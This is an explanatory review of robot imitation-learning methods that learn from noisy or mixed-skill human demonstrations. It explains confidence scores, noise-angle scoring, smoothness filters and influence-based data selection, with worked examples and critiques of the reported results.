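Most poor recordings contain some good moves. If every action has its own score, a learner can use the good moves and discount the rest, without anyone first setting aside a clean set of recordings. Wu and colleagues use a confidence score for this, which is the probability that an action came from the optimal policy. Bu and colleagues, who applied the idea to people steering a robot arm, call the score w. An action's weight is then w/α, where α is again the optimal share of the data.

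Suppose the object the operator wants is straight ahead of the gripper and the operator's noise level is η = 0.9. One press in ten is deliberate, so α = 0.1. Forward presses make up 32.5 percent of the recording, and 10 of those 32.5 points are deliberate, so w is 0.308 for a forward press and 0 for any other. Dividing by α gives weights of 3.08 and 0. After reweighting, the share of forward presses is 0.325 × 3.08 = 1, which matches the intended policy.

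The hard part is getting the scores. Wu and colleagues argue that judging is easier than performing, since a basketball fan can recognize a good play without being able to make it. The methods below get their scores in different ways. Unless noted otherwise, they let the learner practice during training, and none needs anything more from the demonstrator.

### Two ways to use a few scores

Wu and colleagues assume that someone has scored only a small part of the data. Both of their methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a discriminator to distinguish the learner's actions from the demonstrated ones. The learner earns more reward for actions that are harder to distinguish.

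The first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored actions, uses it to score the others, and then runs GAIL with each demonstrated action weighted by w/α. Any errors in the classifier carry over into the GAIL step.

The second method, IC-GAIL, skips the classifier. It mixes the learner's actions with the bad part of the recordings, in the proportions α and 1 − α, and trains the learner until the mixture looks like the recordings as a whole. Since the mixture and the recordings contain the same bad part, they can match only if the learner behaves like the optimal part.

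This works poorly when α is small, because the learner's actions make up very little of the mixture. Suppose there are two actions, one good and one bad. The optimal policy always takes the good one, while the two are equally common in the bad part of the data and in the untrained learner's behavior. In 2IWIL, the good action gets a reward of 1.10 and the bad one 0, whatever α is. In IC-GAIL, the rewards are 0.92 and 0.41 at α = 0.5, but 0.72 and 0.67 at α = 0.05, which barely favors the good action. Wu and colleagues therefore give the learner's actions a share of at least 70 percent in the mixture, even if the true α is lower. This biases the method, but it still reached near-optimal performance on four simulated robot tasks.

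In those tests, a third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two policies saved partway through training. A program supplied scores for 20 percent of the actions. Both methods did much better than GAIL without scores, and on a simulated four-legged robot, both tolerated random errors in the scores. These results are little evidence of how the methods would do with nearly random data, where α would be far below a third, or with human scorers, whose errors may all be biased in the same direction.

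### When mistakes are common

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PN-GAIL* that 2IWIL favors frequent bad actions. In their example, one action has a score of 0.2 and another has 0.8, but the first appears five times as often. Multiplying score by frequency gives 1.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so 2IWIL gives the worse action more reward.

This result is correct under Wu and colleagues' definition. If 0.2 is the probability that the first action came from the optimal policy, then the optimal policy takes that action more often than the second, in a ratio of 1.0 to 0.8. The objection applies when the score is meant to grade how good the action is. The two meanings can give very different scores. When the operator with η = 0.9 presses forward, there is only a 31 percent chance that the press was deliberate, but it moves the robot toward the object, so it deserves a full score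 even if it was an accident.

PN-GAIL treats every demonstrated action partly as an example to follow, with weight w, and partly as an example to avoid, with weight 1 − w. If p is the frequency of an action in the recordings and p_L its frequency in the learner's behavior, the reward is

log[(p + p_L) / ((1 − w) · p + p_L)]

In the example, if the learner chooses evenly between the two actions, 2IWIL gives the worse action a higher reward than the better one (0.75 versus 0.64), while PN-GAIL gives it a lower one (0.13 versus 0.22). Under PN-GAIL, the reward for an action with score w can't exceed −log(1 − w), no matter how often the demonstrator repeats it. For a score of 0.2, the limit is 0.22.

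Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, with four recordings from a mediocre policy for every one from an optimal policy. The scores were grades, because they were based on the true rewards. PN-GAIL came close to optimal performance, while GAIL, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL failed. In its survey of related work, *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) lists this kind of negative term and partial confidence labels among the common ways to handle imperfect data.

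### Learning the scores from a few rankings

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, avoid asking people for scores, partly because a cautious person may give lower scores than an optimist for the same behavior. Their method, CAIL, needs only a ranking of a few recordings. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the learner on the demonstrations, weighted by the current scores, and infer a reward function along the way.
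2. Check whether that reward function puts the ranked recordings in the right order.
3. Change the scores in the direction that most reduces the ranking errors.

The four test tasks used a simulated reaching arm, a simulated four-legged robot, and a simulated and a real arm that each moved a bottle around an obstacle. A person or program had ranked only 5 percent of the recordings, or ten out of 200 for the reaching arm. For the reaching arm and the four-legged robot, the recordings came in equal parts from five policies that ranged from optimal to worse than random. CAIL had the highest average score on all four tasks, but its lead over the next best method was statistically significant only for the reaching arm and the real arm.

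CAIL also did best on the four-legged robot after Zhang and colleagues removed all the optimal recordings, but they acknowledge that the data must still contain some useful behavior. Automatic ranking methods such as D-REX did poorly on these mixtures, possibly because adding noise to a recording that is already worse than random doesn't reliably make it worse.

Bu and colleagues argue that scores from an inferred reward may be wrong because many different rewards fit the same behavior. They also consider a single score for a whole recording too coarse, and think it impossible for a person to score every step. They instead calculate the scores from the robot's movements.

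### The noise angle

The phrase "nearly random" comes from the first version of Bu and colleagues' paper. The published version, *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-Based Inverse Soft-Q Learning* (2024), makes the more cautious claim that demonstrations "often exhibit random behavior".

The task is to move a robot arm to an object and grasp it. At each step, the program measures the angle θ between the direction in which the gripper moved and the straight line to the object. A move straight toward the object has θ = 0° and a move directly away from it has θ = 180°. The researchers choose a *noise angle* θ_n, and any move with a larger angle counts as noise. The score is

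w = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ · (θ/θ_n − 0.5)))

where μ is a negative number that sets how sharply the score falls. If μ is chosen so that the score is 0.01 at the noise angle, and the noise angle is 60°, the scores are as follows.

| Angle from the straight line | Score w |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 |
| 15° | 0.91 |
| 30° | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.09 |
| 60° | 0.01 |

These scores measure how direct each move is, and the formula does not estimate whether the operator made the move deliberately. The program then averages the scores to estimate α.

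The formula applies only to the approach. Closing the gripper takes a few steps, but the task fails without them, so Bu and colleagues keep all grasping steps from successful demonstrations and score them between 1 and 2.

### Filtering noise or penalizing it

Bu and colleagues use the scores in a framework called CIQL, which builds on an existing method, inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn). IQ-Learn trains a single function that determines both the reward and the policy. It searches for the reward that makes the following expression as large as possible and the policy that makes it as small as possible:

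E_demo[φ(r)] − E_learner[r] − H

E_demo is an average over the demonstrated actions, E_learner is an average over the learner's own actions, and H measures how random the learner's policy is. Training therefore raises the reward r for what the demonstrator did and lowers it for what the learner currently does. The function φ(r) = r − r²/(4σ) keeps the reward from growing without limit, and σ sets the reward's scale.

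CIQL comes in two versions. CIQL-E estimates the optimal part of the expert's behavior, much as 2IWIL does:

E_demo[(w/α) · φ(r)] − E_learner[r] − H

CIQL-A follows IC-GAIL and adds the bad part of the recordings to the agent's behavior:

E_demo[φ(r) − (1 − w) · r] − α · E_learner[r] − H

To see the difference, take one recorded action and let ρ be how often the learner takes it, divided by how often it appears in the recordings. With σ = 1, the terms of CIQL-A that involve this action's reward are proportional to

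w · r − r²/4 − α · ρ · r

This is largest when its slope, w − r/2 − αρ, is zero, which gives

r = 2 · (w − αρ)

If α = 0.5 and the learner takes the action as often as the demonstrator did, then ρ = 1. The reward is +1 for an action with w = 1 and −1 for an action with w = 0, so CIQL-A *penalizes* noise. (The first version of the paper sets σ = 0.5, which halves both numbers.)

The same calculation for CIQL-E gives r = 2 · (1 − αρ/w). A perfect action again earns +1. When w = 0, however, the recorded action drops out of the expression, so CIQL-E *filters* the noise. The only term left is −ρr, which keeps lowering the reward as long as the learner takes the action. Once the learner stops, nothing in the data determines the reward, and the neural network may assign it almost any value, whereas in CIQL-A the reward for an abandoned bad action settles at zero.

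If the scores are correct, both versions train the learner toward the same behavior. Leaving aside the randomness term, both rewards are zero when ρ = w/α, which is when the learner matches the reweighted recordings. Penalizing can still make training work better and produce a more usable reward function.

### Hasty, slow and failed attempts

People steered a simulated arm with a handheld device and had 25 seconds, or 500 steps, for each attempt. Bu and colleagues sorted 90 recordings into three groups of 30. In the "better" group, the arm grasped the object in 100 to 150 steps. In the "worse" group, it took 200 to 400 steps, and in the "failed" group, time ran out.

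The researchers compared IQ-Learn, IQ-Learn with noisy moves removed, and both versions of CIQL, using a noise angle of 60°. The table gives average success rates over ten random seeds, with 100 test attempts per seed. Mixed sets contain equal numbers of demonstrations from each group.

| Recordings | IQ-Learn | IQ-Learn, noise removed | CIQL-E | CIQL-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 better | 66.9% | 86.4% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
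| 30 worse | 38.1% | 51.5% | 61.8% | 71.9% |
| 30 better and worse | 27.7% | 51.4% | 60.7% | 91.9% |
| 30 better and failed | 57.0% | 78.3% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| 30 worse and failed | 32.4% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 65.9% |
| 30 from all three groups | 47.3% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| 60 from all three groups | 41.3% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| 90 from all three groups | 32.9% | 64.2% | 85.0% | 90.3% |

CIQL-A's success rate was on average 40.3 percentage points higher than IQ-Learn's. Removing noisy moves accounted for 26.8 of those points. Grading the remaining moves, as CIQL-E does, added only 3.3 points and made results worse in three of the eight rows. This is weak support for the *SynIL* paper's argument that a method should score every action and discard none. Penalizing noisy moves instead of removing them added the other 10.2 points.

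The evidence for penalizing is weakest on the poorest data. CIQL-A beat CIQL-E in seven rows, but their results were too close to tell apart on the mixture of worse and failed attempts.

Some of the other numbers are erratic. IQ-Learn did worse with a mixture of better and worse recordings than with worse ones alone, and simple noise removal went from 76 to 88 to 64 percent as the mixed set grew. Bu and colleagues suggest that more data did not help because the noise angle or the scoring formula was not quite right. Chance differences in which recordings ended up in each set may also have contributed.

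The choice of angle matters a great deal. Using all 90 recordings, the researchers tried angles from 10° to 180° and found that 20° to 60° worked best. A larger angle lets in more bad moves, while a smaller one excludes good moves and leaves less variety. At 10°, CIQL-A did worse than CIQL-E because it penalized good moves it had mistaken for noise. Someone tuning the angle this way for a new task would first need a way to measure success. In the first version of the paper, Bu and colleagues also used the success rate during training to pick which saved copy of the policy to test.

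### Does the reward match what people wanted?

Bu and colleagues argue that penalizing noise is "more aligned with human intent". For their main evidence, they added up the inferred reward over each human recording, discounting later steps. Since the demonstrators were trying to be quick, a good reward function should give shorter recordings higher totals. The correlation between length and total reward was −0.92 with CIQL-A but 0.46 with CIQL-E, so longer recordings tended to get higher totals under CIQL-E.

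Suppose, for example, that one recording has 100 direct moves and another has the same 100 plus 200 wandering ones. If each direct move gets a reward of +1 and each wandering move gets −1, the totals without discounting are 100 and −100. But if filtering has left the wandering moves with an arbitrary reward, say +0.1, the totals are 100 and 120, so the slower attempt scores higher.

The correlation is a good sign that CIQL-A's reward function is usable, but it does not independently test whether the method learned what people wanted. The researchers had already decided that wandering was bad when they defined the score, and longer recordings contain more wandering.

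How often the arm touched the table is more informative, because the demonstrators were told not to touch it and this rule isn't part of the angle formula. In 100 test runs, the arm touched the table 17 times with CIQL-E and 8 times with CIQL-A. The policy trained with CIQL-A was also faster, taking 178 seconds in total compared with 255 for CIQL-E and 346 for IQ-Learn. However, straighter paths might explain some of the reduction in touching, and Bu and colleagues write that the robot seems not to have learned the rule.

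### How much of the intent came from the researchers

The program needs the target's location to calculate the angle. If the table holds a mug and a screwdriver, someone must first specify which one the operator wanted. That was the main thing the learner had to infer in the gripper example.

The formula also assumes that the best path is straight. Suppose the gripper can only move from square to square, and the mug is two squares ahead and three to the left. Going forward is an optimal move, but it is 56° off the straight line and scores only 0.02 at a noise angle of 60°. An operator who carefully steers around a glass also gets low scores for the detour, and CIQL-A penalizes the learner for copying it. Bu and colleagues list avoiding obstacles as an unsolved problem.

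The formula would find useful moves even in recordings made by someone with no goal. If an arm moves in random directions in three dimensions, a quarter of its moves are within 60° of the line to any given target. Filtering would keep those moves and produce data that heads roughly toward the target. High success rates with this score therefore don't show that the learner recovered the goal from the demonstrators. It could still learn from them how to turn the gripper, when to close it and perhaps to stay clear of the table. The four methods in the comparison are all versions of IQ-Learn, so the results don't show how well a hand-written program that drove straight to the object would have done.

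The demonstrations were also far from random. Everyone in the "worse" group completed the task, and IQ-Learn succeeded 38.1 percent of the time from those recordings alone, without any scores. An arm moving at random would very rarely grasp anything. The "failed" recordings may be closer to random, but the researchers never trained on them alone. The experiment shows that scoring can improve learning from slow and clumsy people, but not whether it helps with nearly random demonstrations.

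A harder task shows how much the method depends on the scoring formula. The arm had to learn from 60 recordings of mixed quality to pick up a red block and place it on a green one. The angle score applied only to the arm's approach to the red block.

| Block stacking | IQ-Learn | IQ-Learn, noise removed | CIQL-E | CIQL-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasped the first block | 32.9% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 66.2% |
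| Completed the task | 1.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 7.5% |

CIQL-A doubled the rate of successful grasps, and the completion rate rose from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Even so, about nine in ten of its successful grasps did not lead to a finished stack. Lifting, turning and aligning the block had no comparable rule for telling good moves from bad ones.

### Recordings of what to avoid

Some later offline methods rely more heavily on bad examples. *UNIQ* (2024) trains a policy to differ as much as possible from recordings of undesired behavior. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines this with ordinary imitation of good recordings.

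This makes sense when the bad recordings show something specific to avoid, such as driving into a wall, but it could backfire with nearly random demonstrations. The operator with η = 0.9 rarely reaches the mug, so someone might reasonably label all of that operator's recordings undesirable. But the most common key press in them is still the intended one. A learner trained only on these recordings, to differ from them as much as possible, would avoid the forward key most of all. Penalizing is safer when each action has its own score, as in CIQL-A, because good moves in a failed attempt can still receive a positive reward.

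### When useful actions are rare

If a set of 10,000 recorded actions has α = 0.05, about 500 of them are in the optimal part, or five for each square on a ten-by-ten table. This is very little data even if every score is correct.

Small scoring errors then do a lot of damage. Suppose every useful action correctly gets a score of 1, but each of the 9,500 bad ones gets 0.05 instead of 0. The bad actions together weigh 475, almost as much as the 500 useful ones. The table shows how the same error affects data of different quality.

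| Useful share α | Weight of useful actions | Weight of bad actions | Useful share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| 0.33 | 3,300 | 335 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 495 | 17% |

The errors don't average out, because a score can't go below zero, so any mistake about a truly worthless action raises its score. More recordings with the same bias wouldn't change the percentages.

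Penalizing doesn't solve this problem. At α = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the CIQL-A reward for an action with w = 0 is only −0.1, compared with −1 at α = 0.5. If the program mistakenly scores one kind of bad action 0.05, and α stays about the same, the penalty for that action disappears. If the program scores it 0.1, the learner gets a small reward for taking it.

Errors of this size are common. Liu and colleagues improved the classifier that 2IWIL uses to fill in missing scores, reducing its average error on the four-legged robot from 0.213 to 0.056. In five of their six tasks, the improved classifier's average error was still above 0.05. Those tasks had a much larger share of good data, so errors on nearly random data could well differ.

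*Imitating the Imperfect* tests a scoring model on poor data. When the demonstrators' true levels of expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's estimates were off by less than 0.004. When the levels were between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to about 0.1 on most tasks, which is about as large as the levels themselves, and the model labeled more bad actions as good. Fine-tuning the model in a second stage of training corrected most of these labels.

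## Studies of people with different levels of skill

In 2021, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues released *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* alongside robomimic, a benchmark that lets researchers compare people of different skill on the same tasks. Six people steered a simulated robot arm to drop a can into a bin ("Can"), fit a square nut over a peg ("Square") and do several other tasks. The researchers rated two people as better, two as okay and two as worse, and collected 300 recordings per task. "Transport" needs two arms, so its ratings describe pairs of operators. Separate sets contain only recordings by proficient operators.

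Adding the weaker operators' recordings slightly lowers success, despite greatly increasing the amount of data. In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) trained diffusion policies on robomimic's recordings. On Square, policies trained on the 100 recordings by the better operators succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those trained on all 300. On Transport, the success rate was 42 percent with 50 recordings by the better pairs and 39 percent with all 300.

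Success falls much further when the demonstrators have little practice. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) also used Layman2, in which 15 non-experts recorded Can and Square 300 times each. Policies given exact object positions succeeded at Can 91 percent of the time after training on robomimic and 31 percent after training on Layman2. For Square, the figures were 87 and 44 percent. With camera images instead of positions, success at Can fell from 97 to 5 percent.

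Researchers have responded by estimating each person's skill, removing poor recordings, or allowing for actions that people may have meant to take but did not. None of the methods below requires anything more from the demonstrator.

### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, keep every recording but trust some people more than others. Their offline method, ILEED, needs to know who made each recording, but not how good anyone is. If there is a fixed list of actions, it assumes that a person acts as follows:

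P(a | s) = ρ · P_optimal(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

Here |A| is the number of actions and ρ is the person's skill in state s. This is the noise-mixture model with uniform slips and ρ = 1 − η, so a person with ρ = 0 acts completely at random. For continuous actions, such as arm movements, ILEED divides the variance of the optimal policy's actions by ρ, so the actions of a person with ρ = 0.1 have ten times the variance.

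Skill can depend on the situation, because someone may be good at moving a gripper and bad at closing it. ILEED calculates the skill of person i as

ρ = sigmoid(f(s) · ω_i)

The list f(s) describes how much each of several hidden abilities matters in state s, and ω_i describes how much of each the person has. The sigmoid function turns the combination of the two into a number between 0 and 1. The program adjusts the policy, f and ω together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

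This works like a weighted vote. In the gripper example with four keys, each press multiplies the odds that the operator meant that key rather than a given other key by 1 + 4ρ/(1 − ρ). This factor is 37 at ρ = 0.9 and 1.44 at ρ = 0.1, so about ten presses by the weaker operator count as much as one by the stronger.

The recordings do not always determine the skill levels. Suppose Ann presses forward 62.5 percent of the time and Ben 32.5 percent, and both spread their other presses evenly. An optimal policy that always goes forward explains this if Ann's skill is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1. An optimal policy that goes forward only 62.5 percent of the time explains it equally well if Ann's skill is 1 and Ben's is 0.2. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the true policy is always among the best explanations, and that it is the only one if f is known and the abilities needed in different states overlap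 in a suitable way. The overlap stops the program from lowering everyone's skill in one state without changing it in others. In this example, the ambiguity does not affect a learner that takes the most probable action, because that action is forward under both policies.

The tests covered simulated grid worlds, robomimic's human recordings and chess endgames played by people. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, improving the final reward by an average of 7 percent and at most 60 percent. It did about as well as policies trained only on high-quality demonstrations.

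However, ILEED can mistake consistency for skill. If most operators make the same error, the model fits the data best by rating them as skilled and anyone who avoids the error as noisy.

### Keeping the smoothest recordings

Kulkarni and colleagues instead remove recordings, using a method called RINSE. It relies on a finding from research on human movement that skilled people move smoothly, while hesitation, tremor and awkward controls make movements jerky. RINSE can score recordings in two ways, neither of which requires training a policy first.

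*Spectral arc length* (SAL) breaks the arm's speed over time into slow and fast oscillations. If L_k is the logarithm of the strength of the oscillation at frequency f_k, then

SAL = −Σ √((f_k − f_{k−1})² + (L_k − L_{k−1})²)

The smoothness score is minus the length of the curve that plots a movement's strength against frequency. A smooth movement has little strength at high frequencies, so its curve drops quickly and has few bumps. This makes the curve shorter and the score closer to zero.

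*Trajectory-envelope distance* (TED) fits a simple curve to the arm's recorded path and measures how far the path deviates from the curve. It fits a separate curve to each stretch in which the gripper's contact with the object stays the same, so the sudden change when the gripper grasps something doesn't count as deviation.

Kulkarni and colleagues argue that jerky recordings disagree more about what to do in a given situation, which makes the intended action harder to learn. But discarding recordings also discards information. Suppose a program estimates the intended action in one state by averaging recorded actions, and everyone's errors are centered on zero. A share α of the recordings has variance v and the rest has variance V. With n recordings, the average of all of them has a variance of (αv + (1 − α)V)/n, while the average of the cleaner ones has a variance of v/(αn). Keeping only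 the cleaner ones is better when

V > v · (1 + 1/α)

Keeping only half of the recordings therefore helps if the discarded ones have more than three times the variance of those kept, and keeping only a sixth helps if the discarded ones have more than seven times the variance.

The table gives success rates. Robomimic's operators recorded the demonstrations for the first five rows. The last two rows come from tests on a real robot arm, with 25 trials per policy.

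| Task and demonstrators | Recordings kept | All recordings | Kept by SAL | Kept by TED | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, mixed skill | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% | 75% | not tested |
| Square, better operators | 50 of 100 | 78% | 82% | 82% | not tested |
| Tool Hang, proficient operators | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% | 58% | not tested |
| Transport, mixed skill | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% | 46% | not tested |
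| Transport, better pairs | 25 of 50 | 42% | 54% | 36% | not tested |
| Push Block, real arm | 100 of 200 | 68% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Pick and Place, real arm | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% | 55% |

The better of the two scores matched or beat the full data in six of seven rows, but the worse one fell short of it in four. Someone starting a new task would have to guess which to use. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest SAL for tasks with a lot of free movement and TED for tasks that need precise contact.

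On Push Block, TED's policy succeeded in 22 of 25 trials and the policy trained on the full data succeeded in 17, a difference that could be due to luck. The evidence that TED does better than random choice is stronger, because three policies trained on random halves of the data succeeded in only 44 of 75 trials in total.

### Lay users and older adults

Sojib and colleagues propose an even simpler score, W. They break the gripper's position along each of three axes into frequencies, square the strength of each frequency and add up the squares. They then discard the recordings with the highest W, because they expect erratic movements to contain more high-frequency power.

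As written, the formula doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about frequencies, the sum equals

T · Σ |x_t|²

where T is the number of recorded moments and x_t is the gripper's position at moment t. The order of the positions makes no difference, so shuffling them would turn a smooth movement into a wild zigzag without changing W. A recording gets a high W if it is long or if the gripper is far from the origin of the coordinate system. An operator who spends twice as long in the same places gets four times the W. Unless the software adds a step that the formula omits, W may work mainly because unskilled people take longer. Sojib and colleagues compared it with the length of the path and with jerk, but not with duration. SAL may also favor short recordings to some extent, because a longer one has more frequencies and every jump between neighboring frequencies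 adds to the total.

Selecting recordings by low W yielded useful ones, whatever W measures. The table shows the success rates, over three training runs, of policies trained on all the recordings, the half with the lowest W, or the half with the best human ratings.

| Recordings | All | Lowest W | Best human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, robomimic | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Square, robomimic | 87% | 90% | 85% |
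| Can, 15 lay users | 31% | 86% | 71% |
| Square, 15 lay users | 44% | 79% | 73% |
| Average, including four tests with camera images | 58% | 74% | 72% |

The improvement was largest for lay users. It was smaller with camera images, and policies trained on the best half of the lay users' Can recordings still succeeded only 21 percent of the time.

The team also visited a retirement facility, where five older adults taught a real robot arm to open a microwave. Four were between 79 and 86, and the fifth did not give an age. After half an hour of practice with a 3D mouse and a virtual-reality controller, each person made 15 to 20 recordings, stopping when they got tired or uncomfortable. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot model already trained on much other data, once on all of a person's recordings and once on the 60 percent with the lowest W. They ran each resulting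 policy 20 times.

| Participant | All recordings | Lowest W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 38% |

Everyone's policy improved, although the gains for participants 4 and 5 were one extra success in 20 trials. The filtered sets contained only about 9 to 12 recordings each, so a handful of clumsy examples still worsened π0.5's performance despite its extensive pretraining.

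### Tracing success back to particular recordings

A smooth recording isn't necessarily useful. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to measure usefulness directly by estimating how the robot's success rate would change if training gave one recording slightly more weight.

Retraining the policy once for every recording would take too long, so CUPID uses *influence functions*, which approximate the effect from gradients. An action's gradient describes how to adjust the neural network to make that action more likely. If g_trial is the gradient for an action the robot took in a trial, g_rec is the gradient for a recorded action, and C describes the curvature of the training loss, the effect of the recorded action on the trial action is approximately

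g_trialᵀ · C⁻¹ · g_rec

This is positive if learning from the recorded action makes the trial action more likely. CUPID then takes four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the recordings.
2. Run it several times and give each trial a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For each trial, add up the effects of a recording's actions on the robot's actions and multiply the total by R.
4. Average over the trials, then keep the recordings with the highest scores.

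CUPID gives high scores to recordings that contributed to successful behavior and low scores to those that contributed to failures. The robot has to practice, and someone or something has to judge the trials. CUPID gets the task's goal from these judgments.

Agia and colleagues scored recordings using 100 trials in simulation and 25 on a real arm, where they also ran each finished policy 25 times. The first real task was to tie a figure-eight knot. The 160 recordings fell into four levels of quality, and the poorer recordings contained uneven progress and repeated attempts. CUPID improved on the original success rate by 38 percent on average.

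In the second task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The demonstrator slid the bin in 80 recordings, and in 40 picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding recordings, and its policies succeeded 84 to 88 percent of the time.

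The third task was to pull a book off a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to use a vertical motion. In most of the demonstrations with a white background, nothing lay on top and the book was pulled horizontally, so the robot learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white. After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, the success rate rose from 44 to 84 percent. All the demonstrations in these last two tasks had succeeded, so the policies failed more because of the mix of examples than because the demonstrators lacked skill.

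Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the trials with a small set of good recordings. Their method, QoQ, gives each recorded action the score

max over good actions of (g_good · g_rec)

where both gradients have a length of 1. It uses the maximum because each action resembles only some parts of a good recording. For example, a movement that helps with grasping may have little to do with placing. QoQ then averages the scores over each recording and keeps or discards it as a whole. When the researchers selected single actions instead, they got too many grasping moments and too few of the movements leading up to them.

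In robomimic's Can task, the researchers mixed 100 successful and 100 failed recordings and gave QoQ 10 other successful recordings as examples. Of the actions QoQ kept, 99.4 percent came from successful recordings. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best rival method. In a test on a real robot arm, 40 of the 100 recordings of someone grasping a banana were failures, and QoQ kept 60 recordings. The resulting policy succeeded 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for the best rival, averaged over three training runs. Lee and colleagues don't give the number of trials per run, but the percentages are consistent with ten.

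QoQ can also select recordings for a goal other than the one the demonstrators had. From 80 recordings of people moving a peach, a mango, a snack and a pack of gum, it chose 40 to help a robot move a banana, and the robot succeeded 93.3 percent of the time. Nobody in the 80 recordings intended to move a banana, so the goal must have come from the 10 banana recordings the researchers supplied.

### Why the studies disagree about quality

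Agia and colleagues report that choosing recordings by intuitive measures of quality sometimes leads to worse policies than choosing them at random, but Kulkarni and colleagues report large gains from one such measure.

The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different scores. Agia and colleagues did not test SAL or TED. Their main example of a quality score was DemInf, which favors recordings whose actions vary overall but are predictable from the situation. They also tried adding their own quality score to CUPID.

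The choice of tasks explains more of it. On Transport, both groups found that removing recordings helped. CUPID did best there when combined with the quality score, and the same combination worked best for tying knots. These tasks demand precision, and fumbling in the recordings is a likely cause of failure. Quality scores failed on the bin and book tasks, where the robot needed the less tidy of two strategies. DemInf and the combined version of CUPID both underrated picking up the bin, because people picked it up in more varied ways than they slid it.

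A smoothness score might well lead to the same mistake, since Agia and colleagues describe sliding as the smoother strategy. If a filter ranked every slide above every pick-up and kept half of the 120 recordings, it would keep 60 slides and no pick-ups, leaving the robot without an example of the strategy that works. A random half would include about 20 pick-ups, so filtering by a sensible measure of skill can be worse than choosing at random. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that reducing noise in the data may not help if the filter removes too many of the situations the robot will face. Their tasks did not include a hidden change between training and testing.

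Using smoothness to choose recorded segments that might help with ten new simulated tasks produced mixed results. TED raised the average success rate from 40.6 to 46.2 percent. On one task, which involved cream cheese and butter, success rose from 16 to 48 percent with TED but fell to 8 percent with SAL.

The size of the gains is hard to judge because the baselines differ. Neither Kulkarni and colleagues nor Sojib and colleagues report results for random selections of the same size in their simulations. Kulkarni and colleagues did test random selections on the real arm, and these did worse than the full data. A filter can therefore beat random selection and still not be worth using, as with SAL on Pick and Place. Stopping training early on Square would also make filtering look better than it is, because the policy trained on 50 recordings needed about 40,000 steps to reach 75 percent, while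 the one trained on all 300 needed about 450,000.

Sojib and colleagues also tested CUPID and got an average success rate of 53 percent, compared with 58 percent for unfiltered data. On Square, CUPID lowered success from 87 to 77 percent. This fits Agia and colleagues' finding that removing almost any recording hurts on Square, since Sojib and colleagues always removed half. But when Sojib and colleagues removed just as many using their own score, success reached 90 percent, so the number removed can't fully explain the drop. CUPID also scores each recording separately, so it can keep several that teach the same thing and discard a rarer one the robot needs. Each group ran its rival's method itself, which may also have affected the results.

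Human ratings have similar limits. Agia and colleagues found that removing the lowest-rated recordings reduced success on two of three robomimic tasks. On the lay users' Can recordings, training on the half with the lowest W gave a success rate 15 percentage points higher than training on the half with the best ratings. A clumsy recording may show a robot how to recover from its own mistakes.

The evidence therefore supports filtering demonstrations by smoothness when the demonstrators use much the same strategy and the robot will work under the same conditions as in the recordings. When demonstrators use several strategies, it is safer to check the filter against robot trials.

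### Allowing for nearby actions

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) keep every recording to avoid losing useful ones. Their offline method, Counter-BC, assumes that the person may have meant any action close to the recorded one.

For each recorded action a, the method considers the set of all actions within a distance Δ. The loss for that recording is

−Σ π̂(a′ | s) · log π(a′ | s), with the sum running over the actions a′ in the set

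Here π is the learner's policy, and π̂ is the same policy rescaled so that its probabilities within the set add up to 1. If Z is the total probability that π gives to the set, then π = Z · π̂ inside it, and the loss becomes

entropy of π̂ − log Z

The second term, −log Z, is zero if the policy always acts within distance Δ of what the person did. The entropy is lowest when the policy always takes the same action. The loss does not favor the recorded action over any other action within that distance, so the policy can choose whichever one best fits the rest of the data.

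For example, suppose an operator always means to push a lever to the same position but misses by up to 0.5 in either direction, with every error equally likely. If Δ is also 0.5, every set contains the intended position. After 19 recordings, the positions common to all the sets span only 0.1 on average, so the learner has to choose something close to the intended position.

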